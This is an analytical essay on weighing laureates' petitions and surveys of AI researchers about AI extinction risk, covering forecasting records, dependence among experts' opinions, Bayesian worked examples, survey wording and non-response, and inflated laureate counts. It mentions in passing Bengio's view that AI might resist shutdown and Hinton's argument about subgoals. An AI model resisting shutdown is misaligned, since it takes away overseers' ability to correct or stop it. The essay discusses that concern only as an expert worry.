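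The institute also checked whether participants who did better on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. A reader therefore can't use accuracy so far to choose between 3% and 0.38%, or to decide which forecasters to trust about extinction, with or without prizes.

### Laureates' own predictions

Particular laureates' past predictions may still be worth checking. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thought past success might be the best evidence a layperson has for choosing between experts. In 2000 most people couldn't have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone outside there will know. If an expert's predictions keep coming true, and laypeople couldn't have judged them when they were made, laypeople have a reason to trust that expert's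 next one.

Herbert Simon helped to found the field of AI and won both prizes, sharing the Turing Award with Allen Newell in 1975 and winning the Nobel in economics in 1978 (Conversable Economist, *1957*, 2020). In a 1957 talk quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow rapidly. He and Newell expected a computer to be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, which had plainly not happened by 1985.

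According to Open Philanthropy, early researchers may have been this optimistic partly because some of them thought it would be fairly easy to find out how the human mind works, and that they could then build a machine that worked the same way. Simon's mistake was therefore about an unsolved part of the problem, and anyone forecasting superintelligence also has to guess about unsolved parts.

RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing. That is generous, since almost any prediction about technology can be defended if it has no deadline. But the sceptics of the time didn't do much better. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote, also in 1965, that no chess program could play even amateur chess. This was true at the time, but a program beat him two years later.

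Hinton's best-known failed prediction came at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. Software did become very good at that, so he was more accurate about the technology than about its effect on the profession. Radiologists also examine patients, carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and somebody has to be responsible for the diagnosis. A forecast of extinction likewise has to be right about both what AI will be able to do and what will happen in the world as a result.

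LeCun has erred in the other direction. In a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in January 2022, he argued that a language model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, however powerful the model became. Everyone knows this, but he thought no text explained it. Within little more than a year, chatbots could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun can reply that giving the right answer isn't the same as understanding the physical world. That may be true, but it makes his prediction much harder to test.

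These examples don't show that one side is better at forecasting. Simon and Hinton expected too much too soon, and LeCun expected too little. People also remember these predictions because they failed visibly. Hinton spent decades working on neural networks when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end. That was also a prediction, and a far more important one than his remark about radiologists. Nobody has scored every forecast that laureates have made about AI, as Tetlock did with his experts' forecasts.

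Even a complete collection of these predictions wouldn't test anyone's judgment about extinction risk, because they are all about what machines can do. Someone could be excellent at predicting test scores and have no idea whether a superintelligent system would want to get rid of people. Goldman's method also fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to see that the pessimists had been right.

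Survival would be only weak evidence for the optimists. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10% and the other at 1%. If humanity is still here in 2051, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the reader's trust in the first should fall from 50% to about 48% (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99)). A thousand runs of the world would make it easy to tell which forecaster was more accurate, but we can observe only one run.

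Predictions about the steps that would lead to extinction are more practical to check, and some of them have dates. In the tournament, for example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. The outcome will help show which group's view of AI progress was more accurate, though not which group is right about extinction.

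### When agreement adds evidence

Even mediocre forecasters can be useful in a group. In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's because some people guessed too high, others guessed too low, and their errors partly cancelled out. But if five laureates all overestimate a risk for the same reason, their errors won't cancel out, and their average will be as wrong as their individual estimates.

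Goldman illustrated the problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no weight to the guru's opinion, even though each is as reliable as the guru. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

He also gave a proof, which uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. Let H be some claim, such as "the risk of extinction from AI is high", and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. How much this should move us depends on a ratio:

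P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

If the ratio is 1, X would be equally likely to believe H either way, and we learn nothing. The larger the ratio, the more we learn. Now we discover that a second expert, Y, believes H as well. We multiply the first ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 both when X is right and when X is wrong, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, regardless of whether X is right, since 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

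This can happen in two ways. Y may have separate evidence, like a second witness to the same accident. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, look hard for flaws that X missed, and fail to find any. So a laureate who heard Hinton's argument about subgoals, and tried and failed to refute it before signing a statement, has added some evidence, even though the idea came from Hinton.

Goldman accepted that numbers can matter when nearly all the experts are on one side. But experts are usually more evenly split, and then a smaller group may deserve more trust if its members are more reliable and more independent. He said he wouldn't believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumbered them. Laureates are split on extinction risk too, so counting the names on each side wouldn't settle who is right.

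Some philosophers think Goldman went too far. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argued that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He defended, with qualifications, siding with the view that more experts hold. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who rely on someone else's opinion often do so critically, and that their agreement then carries some weight.

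In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses Lackey's objection with a story about a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at what Beth and Chad wrote. They agree, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Their agreement is worthless if Chad copied blindly, but Lackey seems to be right that it is worth something if he checked Beth's reasoning first.

Some numbers help here. Suppose that the question has two possible answers and that Beth gets five out of six such questions right:

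| What Chad does | Chance that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Copies Beth blindly | 83% |
| Copies Beth, but catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a right answer | 91% |
| Works alone and is as good as Beth | 96% |

Barnett explains that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already knew. You know in advance that Chad will agree if he copies blindly, but not if he sometimes catches mistakes, so his agreement adds something only in the second case. Lackey also considered a Chad who never checks Beth's answer but has first made sure that she is good at logic. Barnett says this gives you a reason to trust Beth, but that the reason is Chad's good opinion of her, which would count just as much if he had missed the exam and copied nothing.

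John Mather's signature on the call to prohibit superintelligence may be like this, if he signed because he trusts the computer scientists who are worried.

People's judgments can also fail to be independent even if they have never met. Barnett imagines two methods for telling a chick's sex, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it struts, each right 90% of the time. One person uses the first method and concludes that the chick is female, while millions of people use the second and conclude that it is male. If nobody can misapply either method, the millions were certain to agree, so an outsider should think the two answers equally likely.

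Hinton and Yoshua Bengio trained in the same field, shared a prize and have written about the danger together, so some of their agreement was predictable. But LeCun has much the same background and disagrees with both of them, so the background can't have determined the conclusion. Bengio also has his own reason for expecting AI to resist shutdown, which is that models learn by imitating people who want to stay alive. Their two opinions together probably deserve more weight than one opinion, but less than two from people who had never read each other's work.

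### How many opinions a list is worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much overlapping opinions are worth. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit it to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If n experts give estimates, and r is the correlation between any two of them, then together they are worth as much as this number of independent experts:

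n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula is based on how far the average of the estimates is likely to be from the truth. If each estimate has an error with variance V (a measure of how widely the errors spread), the average of m independent estimates has an error variance of V ÷ m. The average of n correlated estimates has an error variance of V × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

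Ten opinions with r = 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more people soon stops helping:

| Correlation (r) | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Nobody has measured r for laureates on extinction risk, but it is high in other fields. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many advertising pages it had sold each year, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

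Putting these figures straight into the formula would be a mistake, though, because Clemen and Winkler's model uses the correlation between experts' *errors*, and experts can also agree because they are right. Barnett notes that two people who each get five answers in six right must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they work separately. The formula is therefore best for showing how quickly the effective size of a long list can shrink if its members share their mistakes.

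Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding people who think differently from the rest of a group can improve its average estimate more than adding the best remaining individual. A computer security expert may know less about neural networks than another machine-learning pioneer, but still add more to a list that already includes Hinton and Bengio.

Correlation matters differently when people give probabilities. Suppose a reader and two experts all start at 5%, and each expert moves to 10% after studying the question. If the experts studied the same evidence, the reader should also end up near 10%. If each found separate evidence, the reader should go higher than either of them, to about 19%, because there are two reasons to raise the estimate. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes the same pattern, in which the best combined forecast is usually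 close to a plain average when experts are highly correlated, but independent forecasts reinforce each other. Hinton's 10 to 20% already allows for his colleagues' opinions, so it is a poor candidate for this kind of reinforcement.

Real laureates are connected in ways too complicated for one number to capture. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish between sources who share evidence, sources who share a background and sources who talk to each other. All three can produce the same correlation, but they call for different adjustments. The researchers also found that people tend to overlook how much sources repeat each other when they share evidence, and that dependent sources are sometimes more informative than independent ones. The standard Bayesian tools work for a handful of sources with simple connections, but fail even for a small social network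 whose members discuss the question with each other. Scientists who have argued about AI for years are such a network, so nobody can calculate exactly how much weight their agreement deserves.

People may also sign a public statement because others have. Suppose the organisers show each person the names collected so far. The first two people sign because they are worried. The third has mild doubts but signs after seeing two respected names. The fourth sees three names and has even more reason to ignore any doubts. Economists call this an information cascade. Everyone in it may be behaving sensibly, but most of the later signatures provide no further evidence about AI.

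### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk of extinction from AI is high. A laureate asked to sign a warning will sign with probability 0.3 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. Most laureates decline either way, perhaps because they dislike petitions or haven't thought about the subject.

Each signature is then 1.5 times as likely if the risk is high as if it isn't (0.3 ÷ 0.2). The reader's starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Five independent signatures multiply these odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The new odds are 7.6 to 19, a probability of about 29%.

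If one laureate judged independently and the other four followed, there is only one judgment to count. The odds become 1.5 to 19, or about 7%.

Now suppose all five signers did decide independently, but the organisers also asked ten other laureates, who made up their own minds and declined. A laureate refuses with probability 0.7 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low, so each refusal multiplies the odds of high risk by 0.875, and ten refusals multiply them by about 0.26. The final odds are about 2 to 19, or a probability of roughly 10%.

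These percentages are the reader's confidence that the risk is high, which is different from the chance of extinction. To get from one to the other, the reader has to decide what "high" and "low" mean. If a high risk means a 20% chance of extinction and a low risk means 1%, the results are:

| What the reader learns | Chance that the risk is high | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 2.0% |
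| Five laureates signed independently | 29% | 6.4% |
| Five signed, but four of them followed the first | 7% | 2.4% |
| Five signed independently and ten others independently declined | 10% | 2.8% |

A headline saying that five laureates had signed would be true in each of the last three rows, so a reader who saw only the headline couldn't tell whether to triple their estimate of the chance of extinction or barely change it.

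In this example, a refusal is weaker evidence than a signature because most laureates would decline in any case, so it takes about fifteen refusals to cancel five signatures. Not signing counts as a refusal only if someone asked the laureate to sign. Organisers usually publish the names of those who signed but not of those who declined, so readers rarely have the information for the last row.

The results also depend heavily on how well laureates can tell a high risk from a low one. If a laureate would sign with probability 0.3 when the risk is high and 0.29 when it is low, five independent signatures raise the reader's confidence that the risk is high from 5% to only about 6%. If the probability of signing when the risk is low is 0.1 instead, they raise it to about 93%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The tournament gives some reason for caution about the 93% figure,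 because even among people who had spent months on the subject, accuracy on the questions with known answers did not predict their views on extinction.

Readers who have already studied the arguments should also adjust their estimates less than the table suggests. If someone has read Hinton's case for worrying and raised their estimate because of it, they shouldn't raise it again by the full amount when they learn that he signed. His signature mostly shows that he finds his own argument convincing, which they already knew.

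## What surveys of laureates and AI researchers have found

After the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on par with nuclear war. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he treated the statement as the uniform view of experts and glossed over deep divisions among them. Anyone who relies on a list of signatures can make the same mistake, because the list leaves out the people who disagree.

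In a survey, everyone in a defined group gets the same question, and those who disagree can say so. Readers can then see what share of respondents are worried. But many people never reply, and a small change in the question can change the answers a lot.

### Fifty laureates in 2017

In 2017, the magazine Times Higher Education and the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings ran the best-known survey of Nobel laureates on threats to humanity. They questioned 50 winners of the prizes in science, medicine and economics, about one in five of those alive. The magazine's *Populism and polarisation ‘threaten science’, Nobel laureates say* (2017) reports that 34% named population growth and environmental damage as the biggest threat to mankind, and 23% named nuclear war.

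Only two of the 50 laureates named AI, as The Independent's *Donald Trump, nuclear war and climate change among gravest threats to humanity* reported. WRAL TechWire printed the full ranking, in which AI tied with inequality at 4%, behind disease, selfishness, ignorance, terrorism and ignorant leaders, but ahead of Facebook.

The other 48 laureates may also have thought that AI could cause extinction. A laureate who gave AI a 5% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 10% chance would naturally have answered "nuclear war". Some laureates named several threats, but nobody had to give an opinion about AI. The sample was also small. Even if the 50 had been chosen at random, two out of 50 would be compatible with a true share of about 0.5% to 14%.

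The survey is also out of date. It came five years before ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield and Demis Hassabis had not yet won their Nobels. It also took place during high tension between the United States and North Korea, which Times Higher Education thought had probably increased the fear of nuclear war.

The laureates were all asked one question about AI, but it concerned jobs rather than danger. The question was whether AI or robotics would eventually reduce the need for human researchers. Of the laureates, 74% did not believe so, 24% thought it possible, and one was sure it would happen. One laureate wrote that "only human intelligence and reflection" produce original concepts, which is harder to believe after the mathematics that AI produced in 2026.

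Times Higher Education's *Grand assembly* (2017) called the poll the biggest of its kind. There doesn't seem to have been a later poll of Nobel laureates about AI, and there is no well-known survey of Turing Award winners on the subject. The laureates at the 2026 Vatican meeting that Clarke covered issued a joint declaration, not a poll. So nobody knows what share of today's laureates think AI could cause extinction.

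### The AI Impacts survey

There is much more evidence about AI researchers. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes their answers.

In its main question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that progress in AI would one day lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. It wrote three versions of the question and gave each person one at random. It also asked everyone about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would one day exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely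 good to extremely bad.

| Outcome | People who answered | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, from high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

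A median of 5% means that half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalled that newspapers reported this as researchers thinking there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, so it measured opinions about existential risk rather than extinction alone. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that calling the result a risk of extinction can be misleading. Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about those.

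The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Kauk (2026) reanalysed the answers to the first version in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question. They agreed with one another much more closely than the researchers did, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This adds little evidence about the danger, since the models are probably repeating what they learned from published surveys and other human writing on the subject.

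When asked about high-level machine intelligence, 68% of the surveyed researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Senior researchers gave much the same answers as junior ones, which is weak evidence that Turing laureates in machine learning would be about as divided as their colleagues. The split between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun fits this.

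AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

### The University College London survey

A team at University College London (UCL) asked a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 it emailed 99,516 people who had written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers.

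The question was open-ended, and 3,718 respondents answered it. The researchers sorted the answers by hand, placing some in two or three categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because asking people for one worry shows what comes to mind first, but not how many of them also fear something else. A homeowner whose biggest worry is the mortgage may also worry about fire and pay for insurance against it.

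The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, 2% about advanced AI, 1.6% about unspecified dangers and 1% about disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk would give up to 12%, which would be the largest category. That would be too generous, though, because one of the answers under "advanced AI" only called artificial general intelligence interesting. The UCL team could also merge other categories, and it found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

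The two surveys hardly contradict each other. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years, false information also came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone who considers deepfakes almost certain and extinction 5% likely could easily have answered both surveys this way.

### How wording changes the result

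AI researchers can look very worried or hardly worried at all, depending on what someone asks them:

| Group | Question | Share who seem worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | 47% gave 10% or more |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
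| Computer science professors, 2023 | How do you feel about where we will land with AI in the end? | 17% were pessimistic |
| AI researchers, 2024 (UCL) | Do the risks of AI outweigh the benefits? | 9% thought so |
| AI researchers, 2024 (UCL) | What one thing most worries you? | 3.4% wrote about existential risk |

The two middle results come from surveys by Michael and colleagues and by the Generation Lab, which Grace and colleagues cite. The groups surveyed aren't identical, so question wording may not explain all of the difference. But one person could easily count as worried in the first row and unworried in every other row. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of enormous benefits is an optimist who thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

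Either side could cite the AI Impacts survey. Of the 671 people asked why others worry about future risks from AI, 55% attributed those worries largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% of respondents to another question wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

The three versions of the extinction question are a fairer test of how wording affects answers, because each went to a random group of respondents in the same survey. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10% when people's inability to control AI had to be the cause. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any cause.

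Perhaps naming a cause makes the danger easier to imagine. But the doubled median exaggerates the difference. People like round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half answer 10% or more. That share rose only from 47% to 51%, which could be chance.

Giving people examples of unlikely events may have a far bigger effect. In a study by Karger and colleagues, some college graduates read the odds of other events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before giving their own answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were lower than other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million. For comparison, dividing 5% by a million gives 1 in 20 million.

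Grace doubts that AI researchers' 5% estimate really stands for a tiny number. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who hadn't, even though they'd had more time to compare AI with other unlikely dangers. These are good arguments, but they don't show that 5% is correct.

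Some AI researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many are written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer" and that some require people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He is right that not every researcher accepts this assumption, since only 51% of the UCL respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. But the assumption can't have produced the high figures for extinction, because the three extinction questions don't include it, and more people answered 10% or more on those than on the one question that does.

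Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part in the survey because it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. He thinks such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Grace replied that different concerns together give reason for caution, and that at least one survey should ask about extinction.

Critics also point to AI Impacts' funders, some of which support work on existential risk. Grace says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents. The UCL team has a point of view too, since it wants policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of "speculating on future potential risks". Both teams chose questions that suited their interests, but they published the wording, so readers can judge the results.

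### The people who didn't answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Suppose that 1,000 people are invited, 150 answer, and 75 of those put the risk at 5% or more. The share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 850 would have given 5% or more, to 92.5%, if all of them would have.

The response rate alone rules out very little, because the bias in a survey depends on whether worried people were more likely to answer than unworried ones. If they were twice as likely, a survey in which half the respondents were worried would reflect a population in which only a third were.

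AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting mostly people who were already worried about AI. It offered people $50 and described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. The best evidence against this bias comes from respondents who had thought only a little, or very little, about the social effects of AI smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have joined because the subject worried them, and their median estimate was also 5%.

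That check can't detect people who stayed away because they disapproved, as Dietterich did after reading the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who hadn't taken part to explain why. Only twelve replied, and two cited harm they expected from such research. Grace thinks people who stay away out of disapproval could make up something like 10% of those who don't answer, though probably fewer. In the example, 10% would be 85 people. If all of them would have given less than 5%, and the other 765 resembled those who answered, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 50% to about 46%.

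Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that inviting people by email favours junior researchers, who get less of it. This probably matters little here, since seniority made almost no difference to the answers. Her other complaint, that AI Impacts didn't include the main AI ethics conferences, is harder to answer, because even a high response rate can't correct for leaving people out of the invitations.

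Non-response is a bigger problem for the UCL survey. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses it analysed came from 4.3% of the people it emailed. The team offered no payment, and it acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer. Müller and Bostrom told the researchers they invited to a much smaller survey in 2012 and 2013 that the results would be valid only if nearly everybody answered (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). None of the large surveys comes close to that response rate.

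Survey estimates can depend a lot on who answers. Before a public event on existential risk from AI at Harvard University, audience members answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, but the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced since the researchers were surveyed.

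### Can AI researchers forecast this at all?

Even a survey that everyone answered would show only what AI researchers believe. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and O'Donovan and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future.

The AI Impacts results give these doubts plenty of support. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2047, and the same chance that they could do every human occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. These achievements are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet the forecasts are almost 70 years apart. The respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI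 had helped with both mathematical tasks by the end of 2026.

Grace and colleagues concede that the AI experts they surveyed are not experts in forecasting, and that the predictions aren't a reliable guide. Grace still thinks the predictions are useful, because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. The survey is good evidence against that assumption, even if every forecast in it is wrong. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, even if it is unstated.

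For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, judging the probability and severity of each harm separately. The AI Impacts question about eleven problems combined the two, so its answers don't show whether a person who called for extreme concern thought a harm was likely or thought it would be terrible.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts for new forecasts every few months. Most aren't AI scientists. In *Wave 2* (2025), 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, people from industry and policy think tank staff. This mix may be an advantage for a question that also depends on economics and politics.

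In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

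LEAP's 10% and AI Impacts' 5% describe different events, though a headline writer could easily present the first as twice the second. Only LEAP would count an AI that killed a billion people but left the rest in charge of their future, and only AI Impacts would count one that took permanent control without killing anyone.

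## Counting laureates by explicit rules

Nobody has polled today's laureates about extinction, so anyone who wants a number has to count their public statements and signatures. Campaign organisers, journalists and people who compile tables of p(doom) figures do this, usually without explaining how. Some of their totals include people who never won a prize, and many combine laureates who fear extinction with laureates worried about something else.

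### Organisers' totals

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* advertise "15 Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients". The signatories they display do add up to fifteen:

| Connection with a prize | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel in physics | Geoffrey Hinton (also a Turing laureate), John Hopfield, Giorgio Parisi | 3 |
| Nobel in chemistry | Jennifer Doudna | 1 |
| Nobel in economics | Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu, Oliver Hart | 3 |
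| Nobel Peace Prize | Juan Manuel Santos, Maria Ressa | 2 |
| Turing Award only | Yoshua Bengio, Joseph Sifakis, Andrew Yao | 3 |
| Worked for an organisation that won the peace prize | Ahmet Üzümcü, Jean Jouzel, Riccardo Valentini | 3 |

Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) when it won the 2013 peace prize. Jouzel and Valentini helped run the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which shared the 2007 prize with Al Gore. The prizes went to the organisations and not to these three people, so only twelve of the fifteen are laureates.

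The organisers can't reach fifteen without counting the IPCC. Even if they counted Üzümcü, and counted Hinton once for each of his prizes, they would have only fourteen. The only other possibility is that a laureate signed and the organisers chose not to display the name, which seems unlikely.

After the IPCC won the Nobel Peace Prize, it sent certificates to scientists who had contributed substantially to its reports, thanking them for their part in the award, and some of them came to be known as Nobel laureates. In October 2012 the panel issued a statement saying that it is incorrect to call any of its officials, or any scientist who worked on its reports, a Nobel laureate. It suggested saying instead that the person contributed to the reports of the IPCC, which won the prize.

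The Red Lines organisers note beside Üzümcü's name that he received the peace prize "on Behalf of the OPCW". They are less careful with Jouzel, whom they call a "Nobel Peace Prize co-Recipient as a Vice-Chair of the IPCC", and Valentini, whom they credit with the prize as a member of the panel's board. That prize went to the IPCC and Gore. Journalists are more likely to repeat a total than to check fifty job titles. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported at the launch that "10 Nobel Prize winners" had signed. The displayed list contains nine people with a Nobel of their own, or ten if Üzümcü is counted.

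The Future of Life Institute made the same mistake when it launched its call to prohibit superintelligence. In the press release, Hardin announced "five Nobel Laureates" and identified Beatrice Fihn, Frank Wilczek, John Mather and Acemoglu as laureates. Hinton must be the fifth. But the 2017 peace prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which Fihn ran. She accepted it in Oslo with Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor of the Hiroshima bombing, and accepting it did not make either of them a laureate. The correct number is four, three of them in physics.

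These errors are small. Fifteen should be twelve, ten should be nine, and five should be four. But they all raise the total, and a campaign has little reason to look for errors that do that.

Adding the lists together creates a bigger problem. The next table shows how many laureates are known to have signed each of the six joint statements, based on the prizes they hold today. Hinton is counted in both of the last two columns.

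| Statement | Laureates advertised or reported | Known signers with a prize of their own | Nobel in physics | Turing Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on extinction, May 2023 | "Turing Award winners" | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | 15 Nobel and Turing | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 5 Nobel, besides Bengio | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | No total | 2, though more took part in the meeting | None known | None known |
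| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | 16 Nobel | Up to 16 | None known | None known |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | "Nobel laureates" | 3 | 1 | 1 |

This count excludes the Rome Declaration and the economists' statement because no full list of the laureates who signed them is available. The other four statements have 26 laureate signatures from 19 people. Hinton and Bengio each signed three, and Acemoglu, Hart and Sifakis each signed two. Adding up Nobel and Turing winners separately for each statement would count Hinton six times, because he has won both prizes.

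Dates can also cause double counting. Someone keeping a list of AI warnings could easily enter the superintelligence statement twice, because its press release is now dated five months after the launch.

The count also depends on whether it includes prizes won after signing, which can raise the total without any change in opinion. When the Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction, the signers included four known Turing laureates (Hinton, Bengio, Martin Hellman and Sifakis) and no known Nobel laureates. The same signers now include five Turing laureates and two Nobel laureates, because Andrew Barto later won a Turing Award and Demis Hassabis and Hinton won Nobel Prizes.

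### Headlines and p(doom) tables

Mint attributed the statement about Anthropic to "a coalition of Nobel laureates, academics and technology industry leaders". It named two Nobel laureates, Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, and the Turing laureate Judea Pearl. The National put the number of signers at 80 or more when the statement came out, so the headline "Nobel laureates accuse Anthropic" would describe about one signer in forty. The National mentioned Pearl but neither Hart nor Glashow, so a reader who relied on it would find no Nobel laureates among the signers.

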